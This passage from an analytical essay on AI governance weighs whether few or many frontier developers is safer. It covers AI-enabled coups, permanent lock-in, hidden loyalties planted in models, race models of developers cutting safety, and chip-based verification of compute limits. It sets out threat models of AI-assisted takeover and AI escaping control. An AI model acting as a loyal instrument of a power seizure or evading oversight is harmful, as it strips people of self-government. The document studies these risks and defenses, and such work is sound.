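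Dependence can build up in the same way inside the state. *AI Behind Closed Doors* distinguishes deliberate coups from an unintentional seizure of power, in which governments come to need a company's AI for critical strategic operations. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a general sequence in which authority over important decisions passes to arrangements that run on AI, human influence over those arrangements erodes, and eventually no realistic way of restoring it remains. They add that delegation alone does not amount to losing influence, because people who can still replace the system or revise the arrangement have kept theirs.

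The usual defences against a coup would not work against this process. An audit for hidden loyalties finds nothing when nobody has introduced any, and there are no conspirators to arrest. The number of developers also matters less. A government that can choose among twenty AI companies does not depend on any one of them, but the twenty together could make its citizens as economically irrelevant as a monopoly would. Countries without developers would be even worse off, because their workers would lose wages while other countries could tax the profits. This is a good argument for sharing the ownership and revenue of AI across borders, but a weaker one for having more frontier developers.

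### Whether concentration is enough

Sienicki and Sienicki also state the main objection to this line of thought. They write that concentrated access to AI could give a few organisations disproportionate authority, but that this does not by itself establish a catastrophe or a permanent loss of influence. Anyone who claims more has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They also do not regard wide diffusion as automatically safe.

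History supports the objection. Most people who have held enormous power eventually lost it or died, and their successors then changed course. The figures on compute and notable models show who leads today, but they don't show that the lead will last.

Stead and Hobbs count a concentration of power as extreme only if it meets three conditions: AI enables a small group to acquire power, the group uses that power to disempower the majority, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. They then describe how AI could disable each of the forces that have corrected concentrated power in the past.

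- A leader's own colleagues can depose him, but not if AI systems have taken over their work and carry out his wishes directly.
- Workers and soldiers can withhold their labour, but this achieves nothing once machines do the work and the fighting.
- A rival country can overtake a badly run one, unless a lead in AI keeps reinforcing itself.
- Leaders die and societies change their values, whereas an AI system could hold to a dead leader's values indefinitely.

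*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports the last of these. A regime can never be sure that its human followers will stay loyal, but it could make AI followers loyal almost permanently, and could in effect store and copy itself. AI surveillance would help it find dissidents, but could also help a democracy find people plotting a coup, so such surveillance favours whoever holds power when it arrives.

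This reply offers a mechanism but little evidence that it will work. Each step requires AI that can do nearly all of the relevant work, because any people who are still needed can refuse to cooperate. Mechanics who maintain an army of drones, for example, could go on strike. The argument is therefore about a future in which AI is much more capable and a few people control it. That future could be catastrophic even if the rulers were kind, because a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be a lasting loss of self-government. 80,000 Hours also thinks that people willing to seize power would often have other bad traits, and cites the Khmer Rouge, which murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in four years.

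### What 272 experts estimated

There are no past cases to count, so expert opinion is the closest available substitute for measurement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method. Participants gave anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revised their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 risks, but experts rated only those in which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that current practices continue, and again assuming that organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce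 the risk.

| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, current practices (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as weapons development or deception | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race among developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The estimates for concentrated power and racing differ by 1.4 points and their intervals overlap almost entirely, so they do not show that concentrated power is more dangerous. The larger gap after mitigation gives more reason to think that concentrated power is harder to fix. One participant called power centralization perhaps the most stubborn of the risks, since the organisations that build AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations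 brief, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They also say that their design cannot show whether a bigger drop means that a risk is easier to reduce.

The wording of the question is a greater problem. Its full title was "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its description covered power and resources gathering in certain groups and making society more unequal. It did not mention coups, so the answers don't distinguish experts who expected billionaires to get richer from those who expected the end of democracy.

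The threshold for catastrophe is also low for this purpose. A financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, would qualify, as would more than a million deaths or worldwide authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The 18.0% therefore includes outcomes other than a seizure of power, and an estimate for that alone could be far lower.

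The respondents were specialists in AI risk, without a record of accurate forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. About 79% came from Europe or North America, so the survey is a poor guide to opinion in the countries that inclusion is supposed to help. Its best evidence on this subject is that 23.5% of the experts included power centralization when asked to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Those who prefer few developers can't dismiss the worry as fringe, although the experts did not say whether bringing in more countries would relieve it.

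### More countries with strong AI

If strong AI spread from two countries to twenty, a group that captured one government and its AI would face nineteen others with systems of similar quality, and would be less likely to dominate the world. This is the best argument for including more countries that follows from this mechanism, but in the scenario, comparable systems are not spread this widely in 2035.

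Spreading advanced AI to more countries also creates more opportunities for a small group to seize power. A would-be dictator needs better AI than his domestic opponents have, but not the best in the world. If twenty countries have advanced AI, a president, general or company executive could try to seize power in any of them. Some of these countries have weaker courts and a more recent history of coups than the first two. By 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people already live without free and fair elections. Their rulers could use loyal AI to make their existing hold on power permanent.

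Whether a lower chance of world takeover outweighs additional national seizures depends heavily on how long the national seizures last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wider access to AI leads to ten additional national seizures, each in a country of 50 million people and each lasting 40 years. That makes 20 billion person-years under usurpers. A takeover of the whole world, with 8 billion people, for a century would make 800 billion. Wider access would then do more good than harm if it cut the chance of a world takeover by more than 2.5 percentage points. If loyal AI kept the national regimes in power for a century too, wider access would have to cut that chance by more than 6.25 points.

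National regimes may be less durable than a world regime, because a usurper in one country still has foreign rivals who can shelter his opponents, refuse him trade or threaten him, while a world ruler would have none. But 80,000 Hours says that AI might let states make permanently binding commitments, and that a regime could use threats to make others promise to recognise it forever. A world of many powers could then become a collection of permanent dictatorships.

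80,000 Hours grants that having a sole developer could reduce both racing and misuse, but argues that the struggle to become that developer could make everyone more reckless in the meantime. It considers the net effect on other AI risks unclear. That seems fair, since the recklessness would come before one side had won and the benefits could begin.

Including more countries in AI governance also cannot supply the balance of power that prevents a coup, which is mostly inside a country, between its government, legislature, courts, armed forces and companies. Giving Brazil a frontier model, for example, does nothing to help an American court resist an American president. Inclusion-first governance gives seats to states, and governments represent states in international bodies, so a head of government plotting a coup would have his own ambassador in his country's seat.

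### Remedies at home and a seat at the UN

Most of the remedies that 80,000 Hours lists would not change the number of developers. Some limit what AI will do for the people who control it. Developers would train models to obey the law, and outside critics would look for gaps in the documents that specify how models should behave, so that models refuse to help anyone seize power. Auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, and tighter security would stop insiders from tampering with training. Other remedies shift the balance of power between people. Developers would share their best systems widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Governments would protect whistleblowers and require developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they use them.

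These measures are compatible with having few developers. Shared access spreads capability, but in a controlled way. If a legislature's audit office gets a frontier model, one more institution has access, and it has a strong interest in exposing a plot by the executive.

The groups expected to manage AI risks include those most likely to seize power, which makes rules against a seizure hard to enforce. Experts in the Delphi survey assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to general-purpose developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. 80,000 Hours concedes that closer government oversight of AI companies could make a company coup harder but a government coup easier. An auditor whom the president can dismiss, for example, offers little protection against a power seizure by the president. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent oversight bodies that could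 subpoena evidence from companies, and public AI infrastructure so that states and citizens do not depend entirely on company-controlled systems. It would also require human override in high-stakes fields and set expiry dates on any decision-making authority that people grant to AI.

Compared with these, a seat in the UN Dialogue offers very little, because it gives no power to inspect a model or protect a whistleblower. If governments ever gave foreign overseers such powers, they would have one advantage, which is that a head of government can't sack them. But they would also bring their own governments' interests, and no major power is likely to give foreign inspectors deep access to systems it relies on in war.

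The remedy closest to inclusion is building data centres in democracies outside the United States, so that more countries can run advanced AI. A host government could switch off machines on its soil if a faction in Washington tried to use them to seize power. The proposal covers only democracies, while the UN's approach includes every state. The mechanism described here provides a good reason for the restriction, since compute in a dictatorship strengthens a ruler whom nobody can vote out.

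Better protection against theft slows the spread of AI, which by itself concentrates power. 80,000 Hours still expects it to reduce the danger overall, because it also makes it harder for insiders to plant hidden loyalties in the systems or misuse them. Nobody has tested that judgement, or most of the other judgements. In September 2025 the organisation knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem and one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

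## Race models: why more developers can mean more danger

The case for few developers relies heavily on the danger of racing. Mathematical models can test the logic of that argument, because a modeller can add developers one at a time, hold everything else fixed and calculate the effect on the risk. Many start from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). These models can show which assumptions make extra developers dangerous and which make them harmless, but they don't measure how real companies behave.

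### Skill, caution and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

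A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when its maximum, µ, is larger. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which can make up for the largest possible difference in skill at µ = 1 but at most a quarter of it at µ = 4.

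Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. When all capabilities are public, only the best two teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by D and has chosen safety level s. The runner-up can overtake by going just below s − D, which gives it a chance of about s − D of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays when

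s − D > s(1 − e), or more simply s > D/e.

The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to D/e, capped at 1, where D is its lead. If it chooses a higher level, the runner-up could overtake it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay in front.

Extra teams add danger because they shrink the lead. The average gap between the best two of n teams is µ/(n + 1). With e = 1 and µ = 1, the leader's average safety level is therefore 1/(n + 1), and the expected risk is n/(n + 1). When µ is larger than e, the lead is sometimes big enough for full precautions, and the risk becomes

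1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

The table gives the results for full enmity, along with two cases in which the teams know less.

| Teams | µ = 1, capabilities public | µ = 4, capabilities public | µ = 4, each team knows only its own | µ = 4, nobody knows any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% | 33% | 20% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% | 64% | 60% |

Racing also leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff, which is 1/6 for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1. If both teams had to take full precautions, the more capable one would still win, and each team's expected payoff before learning which it was would be 1/2. Both would therefore gain from a rule requiring full precautions, but a team that followed it alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

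Much of the risk comes from the first few rivals. At µ = 1, cutting the number of teams from ten to five lowers the risk of disaster by only eight points, and with two teams it is still 67%. This is a strong reason to have one developer but a weak reason to prefer five developers over ten. At µ = 4, the same cut lowers the risk by twenty points, so the value of having few developers depends on how much speed a developer gains by being careless, which nobody has measured.

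Reducing enmity can lower the risk as much as removing teams. At µ = 1, halving the enmity among five teams cuts the risk from 83% to 67%, the same as for two teams at full enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging into joint projects. They also recommend mergers as a way to reduce the number of teams.

### What the teams know about one another

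The model's strangest result is that risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team then chooses a safety level of µ/(en), again capped at 1, so the risk is zero whenever µ is at least en. At µ = 4, this allows up to four teams without any risk at full enmity, and up to eight at half that enmity. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the real world was close to this case, because developers knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build or which route would work.

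More teams can even lower the risk when each knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the formula gives a risk of 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. With ten teams, though, the risk rises to 3.8%, because even fairly capable teams cut corners when they have so many rivals.

This complicates the case for having few developers so that governments can inspect them, since each developer could learn from inspections how close its rivals are. But the model's teams choose their precautions once, and nobody checks or enforces them, so the model leaves out the main purpose of inspection.

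Secrecy has the opposite effect in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm's technology passes what safety research can handle. If each firm can see the other's progress, it can respond to a rival's acceleration by speeding up too, and this threat helps keep both of them slow. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, one that breaks from restraint can build a lead before its rival reacts, so restraint is harder to sustain. Real developers constantly revise their plans, so this model is the better guide to whether inspection would help.

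Fudenberg and Koh also find that whether firms race depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. When it is intermediate, firms may either race or hold back, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Two selfish firms can therefore restrain themselves without government intervention if they recognise that the danger is serious.

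### More developers in newer models

That model has only two firms, so it can't show the effect of adding a third. The same is true of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which acknowledges that the real race may include more companies and smaller states. Two economic models from 2026 do vary the number of firms, and both support the few-developers view.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people across all intellectual work. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them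 worse off. Consolidation can improve welfare, but so can the entry of a cautious public developer. An extra developer might therefore lower the risk if it is more cautious than the others.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership, but the lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab will accept it. For N labs the answer is

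Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the competitive value of a month's head start, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With three labs, delay must remove 8.3% of hazard a month. If a single rule set the pace for all of them, the threshold would be r alone, or 0.25%.

In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the value of a head start so that three labs would race at the assumed speed. The example is therefore not evidence that the real risk is near 75%. It does isolate the effect of rivalry, because Gan assumes that adding labs would not change the risk if they all kept the same pace.

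The common rule lowers the three labs' risk to 6%. With N = 1 the threshold is also r, so a single lab would go just as slowly and run the same risk. In this model, a monopoly and a binding rule for many labs prevent accidents equally well, so someone who fears concentrated power has a reason to prefer the rule.

But the rule would have to cut research to almost nothing, stretching an 18-month period to 69 months. If it could delay the labs by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47%, not much better than letting two labs race. Voluntary restraint by one of the three labs would leave the risk at 57%, because the other two would slow down only partly. Making every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, would leave it at 54%. That last result matters for any oversight body that checks a developer's precautions but cannot limit its speed.

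Gan finds that the race would also end if every lab published its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. The model leaves out foreign rivals and considers only the danger of AI escaping control, so it doesn't account for malicious people using the published findings.

Competition can also lead a firm to delay entering a market so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments, as Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition*. They find a race to the bottom more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. How hard developers race might therefore depend on how similar their methods are, as well as on how many developers there are.

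Laboratory games give some evidence about how people respond to a race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a safe step moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe step by 1.5. The company in the lead at the end wins a prize, but may lose everything if it took unsafe steps. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants often chose the unsafe step even when the maximum risk of such a loss was 90%, and that those who were behind chose it more often than those ahead. This gives some reason to worry about new developers that start from behind. But participants in these games risked only their own winnings, and people might be more careful with everyone's lives.

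### Whether anyone has to race

Advocates of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the payoffs this view implies. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. So both sides race, and each gets 2 rather than 3.

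They think these payoffs are wrong because they leave out most of a race's effects. A race increases the risk that AI escapes control and leaves less time for safety research. It also gives a country a reason to attack first if it fears its rival is about to gain permanent military superiority. They concede that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because one side's decision to race influences the other's. Diplomacy and carefully designed deterrence could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

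*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, makes a similar argument formally. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse for a team at full enmity than a rival's safe win. Roussel and colleagues allow it to be much worse, and find four possible situations.

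- If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does.
- If both fear a rival's victory more than catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are close in capability.
- In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause.
- If one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the weaker state races to catch up.

Only the second is the race that pessimists regard as inevitable. The third is the most promising for diplomacy, because the two states already want the same outcome and lack only assurance from each other. The fourth weakens the case for letting one country keep a comfortable lead for safety's sake, because the laggard could take advantage of the leader's caution. Nobody knows which situation the United States and China are in, because it depends on how each government privately weighs losing control against losing the race. *Superintelligence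 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

### When the safe winner is the danger

The models account for accidents better than for concentrated power. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, losing teams can dislike a rival's victory, and at full enmity they dislike it as much as a disaster. But the model's total risk includes only accidents, so a race that ends with one team safely in command of everyone else counts as a success. Roussel and colleagues give the loser of a safe race a payoff that can fall to zero but no lower, and in Gan's model the loser only misses a commercial prize. By contrast, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list of catastrophic risks includes the possibility that whoever controls an obedient AGI could use it to dominate the world.

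A small addition to the first model shows how much this matters. Let a be the chance of an accident, and let q be the chance that a safe winner uses its AI to seize power permanently. The total risk is a + (1 − a)q. At µ = 4, with full enmity and public capabilities, a is 23% with two teams and 45% with five. If q is 50% in both cases, the totals are 61% and 73%. Five teams are still more dangerous than two, but the difference has halved, because some of the extra accidents happen in races that would otherwise have ended in a seizure of power.

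The order can reverse if rivals can restrain the winner. Suppose the four losers of a five-team race could always prevent a seizure, but the loser of a two-team race could not. Five teams would then be safer whenever q for the two-team race was above 29%. If having five teams only halved the chance of a seizure, q would have to be above 45%. These cases are invented, but they show that the accident models cannot establish how many developers there should be without an estimate of q.

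Whether rivals could restrain the winner depends on how far behind they are. In the race model, the average lead with five teams is half the lead with two. A narrow lead forces the leader to take risks during the race, but it may also leave the others strong enough to resist the winner afterwards. People who favour few developers emphasise the first effect, while those who worry about concentrated power emphasise the second.

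Both arguments weaken if winning is not decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the first developer of AGI would gain complete domination, and point out that if it did not, the losers might eventually catch up. Developers would then have less reason to cut corners, and losing would be less dangerous. If winning is decisive, the runners-up cannot restrain the winner however many they are, so adding developers brings more accidents without more protection. More developers help most in the intermediate case, where a lead is large enough to abuse but small enough for rivals to counter.

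Fear of concentrated power also makes the race more dangerous. A team that expects the winner to rule over it has high enmity, and high enmity makes the leader neglect safety. An agreement that gave the losers a share of the benefits and a say over the winner's AI could therefore reduce accidents without changing the number of developers. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a smaller advantage for the winner also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. The race models therefore give a reason for inclusion, though it concerns who shares and oversees the result more than who builds it. The losers would also have to believe the promise, which is difficult if the winner could break it without consequences.

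### One holder is enough

More holders of a dangerous technology can bring more danger even when they are not rivals and all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each take an action that would affect everyone. Each acts only if she thinks the action would do good overall, but any of them can be wrong. If the action is harmful, it will still be taken if even one person is too optimistic about it.

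If each of N holders of a powerful model has an independent chance p of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 2%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance is 9.6% with 5 holders and 64% with 50. The same arithmetic applies to deliberate misuse.

One of their historical examples resembles the dispute over AI. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, sincerely objected to this concentration of power, believing that secrecy let a security elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and published it, judging that the benefit outweighed the help it would give to countries that wanted the bomb. By publishing, they overrode the judgement of everyone who had kept the secret.

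Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people should always defer to the group. They acknowledge that much recognised progress came from dissidents who defied their contemporaries, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this point central to its objection. They give as a hard case Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong. An employee who exposes a plot inside an AI company would be a unilateralist in the same sense. The curse is a better argument against releasing something irreversible and deadly than against exposing wrongdoing.

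*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* emphasises that well-meaning holders can also allow for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence before they act. This requires each of them to know roughly how many others could act, and it does not restrain a holder who intends harm.

### Many checks

The same arithmetic makes larger numbers safer when each person can stop an action instead of taking it. If each independent check stops half of all bad decisions, five checks let through 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A world with 5 developers and 5 effective overseers could therefore have the lower of the two disaster figures and the benefit of repeated checking. The 50% rate is again an illustration, since nobody knows how often an inspector would catch a dangerous model.

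This result depends on each overseer being able to stop the decision alone. If the five decided by majority, and each still recognised a bad decision only half the time, half of the bad decisions would get through, the same as with one overseer. Majority voting improves on a single judge only when the voters are right more often than not. A forum where many countries can comment but none can stop a decision does not provide this protection.

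Bostrom and colleagues describe how vetoes create the same curse in reverse. If each of five overseers wrongly blocks 10% of good decisions, together they block 41%. That may be acceptable for decisions to train or release a potentially catastrophic model, because a mistaken refusal usually means only delay. It is much worse for decisions to act against a developer that has broken the rules, because one member could protect the offender, as permanent members of the UN Security Council have used their vetoes to protect allies. A sensible oversight body might let any member pause a dangerous project but require a majority to lift a sanction or prolong the pause.

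In Bostrom and colleagues' calculations, a majority vote does almost as well as perfect knowledge would. They don't commit to it, however, and they see a problem in deciding who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the result may favour action, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have developed the ability. A vote among frontier developers would have this bias, since it would exclude every organisation that stayed out of frontier AI because of the danger. It would also exclude the millions of people the decision affects. But Bostrom and colleagues also note that it may be unfair to give a vote to a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result.

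Correlation weakens both calculations, because they assume that holders and overseers fail independently. Suppose half of each holder's 2% risk comes from a flaw in a model they all share. The chance of at least one disaster among 50 holders then falls from 64% to about 40%, but the shared flaw would cause a disaster at all 50 at once. Suppose also that half the time the five overseers rely on the same test and so reach the same verdict. They then let through about 27% of bad decisions instead of 3%.

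Oversight is probably the more vulnerable of the two. Inspectors in different countries may all depend on results that the developer has chosen to share, whereas terrorists can each be a separate danger without coordinating. The inspectors provide more than one check only if they have sources of information that the developer does not control.

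## The chip supply chain as a way to verify limits on AI

Developers buy most of their training chips through a supply chain of very few companies, so the chips could give inspectors a source of information that developers do not control. This supply chain is the most practical evidence for the claim that concentration makes AI governable. But a government could make use of concentration among chip suppliers without wanting AI development to be concentrated too.

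### From lithography to the cloud

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced processors, including the AI chips that the American company Nvidia designs. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists all three among the companies that each hold at least 80% of their world market. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI processors above 90%.

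A processor is of little use for AI without very fast memory beside it. Only three companies make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies processors, memory and packaging as the three main bottlenecks in AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. A government that wanted to limit AI chips without disrupting the rest of the electronics industry would therefore do best to watch packaging and memory. Memory's share of AI chip component costs also rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so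 South Korea matters more to this chain than the usual focus on Taiwan suggests.

The chain ends in data centres, many of which belong to cloud companies that rent out their chips. The UN panel puts the combined share of the three largest cloud providers at over 60%. They control less of their market than ASML does of its own, but cloud companies know which customers rent large numbers of chips and for how long.

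The most concentrated stages of the chip supply chain all come before the chips reach AI developers. Fifty frontier developers could buy their chips from the same factories as five, and an inspector at those factories could count the chips just as easily. The supply chain is therefore a good argument that governments can enforce limits on AI, but a weaker argument for having few developers.

### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

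Sastry and colleagues wrote the first full statement of the case for governing AI through compute. The 19 of them included researchers at OpenAI and Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel. They compare compute with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and talented people. Anyone can copy an algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can easily tell who is using it. Chips differ in three ways that matter to a regulator:

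- They are detectable, because frontier training takes thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power.
- They are countable, and their speed is known, so a regulator can estimate what a given number of them could do in a month.
- A seller can withhold them, since two people cannot use the same chip at full capacity at once.

The concentrated supply chain strengthens all three. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could set up an international registry of AI chips, require cloud companies to report large training runs, limit how many chips can work together, or require several parties to approve a risky run. They describe these as possibilities and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

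A government might check training instead of waiting to see how people use the finished model, because training takes much more compute and is easier to detect. Running a single copy takes so little compute that nobody could find every user, and thieves may steal a model that its developer never released.

But the amount of compute is only a rough guide to danger. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised models, such as those built for military use, could pose major risks while needing little compute. Inspectors might correctly confirm that every country had obeyed a compute limit and still miss such a model.

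### How inspectors would check a limit

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second at its peak. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a run at the limit takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or roughly 700,000 chip-hours. A thousand H100s would finish it in about 29 days, and ten thousand in about three.

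*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how one government could check that another was keeping to such a limit. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless developers first solve major safety problems. The check would have four stages.

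1. Registration: governments declare the chips they already have, and factories record each new one.
2. Location: inspectors visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave.
3. Exclusion: inspectors set aside sites that have too few chips, or the wrong kind, to contribute to a forbidden run.
4. Accounting: each remaining data centre keeps a log of what its chips did, and inspectors check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a violation.

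Accounting is the hardest of these. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, and a forbidden run would use less than 1% of them. To rule out a run scattered across the whole year, inspectors would have to account for over 99% of the chip-hours. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for over 99.9%. Inspectors therefore have the least room for error at the largest sites, although those sites are the easiest to find.

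One way to check the log is for the data centre to hand over the code and data for some of its declared work, so that inspectors can rerun a sample on other machines and see whether they get the same result. Both governments would need to trust that those machines would not leak the developer's secrets, but Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes.

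Other checks reveal less to inspectors. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers users' questions mostly sends out short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest letting chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly with anything outside the group. The data centre could still serve users but would be poorly suited to training a large model. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so China might find this easier to accept.

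*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, recommends combining six kinds of evidence. Three come from machines: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three come from people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each could in principle expose a violation without the others, so a cheating government would have to evade all six.

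### What works now

Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately. Whistleblower programmes and interviews also need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues point out that they are less useful when few people know about a violation, or when those who know are loyal to the people in charge. For example, a secret project with thirty carefully chosen engineers might never produce a whistleblower.

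Inspectors can also verify today that a data centre is switched off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats shutdown as the reliable last resort when inspectors cannot tell what a site is doing. A complete halt would therefore be technically easier to verify than a rule that allowed some work and prohibited the rest. But it would be much more disruptive, because hospitals and businesses would lose the AI services they use.

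The moderate rule needs tools that hardly exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility and finds that those a treaty needs most still require research. These include on-chip meters that count operations, proofs that a training run happened as declared, and hardware off-switches. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the machine-based checks until there is substantial progress.

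Research from 2026 is still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's network traffic in a way that rival governments could both trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip, including recordings in which training was hidden among declared work for users. This is the right kind of test because it includes an attempt to cheat. But measuring a chip on a laboratory bench is very different from monitoring a data centre whose owner has a government's resources and wants to fool the sensor.

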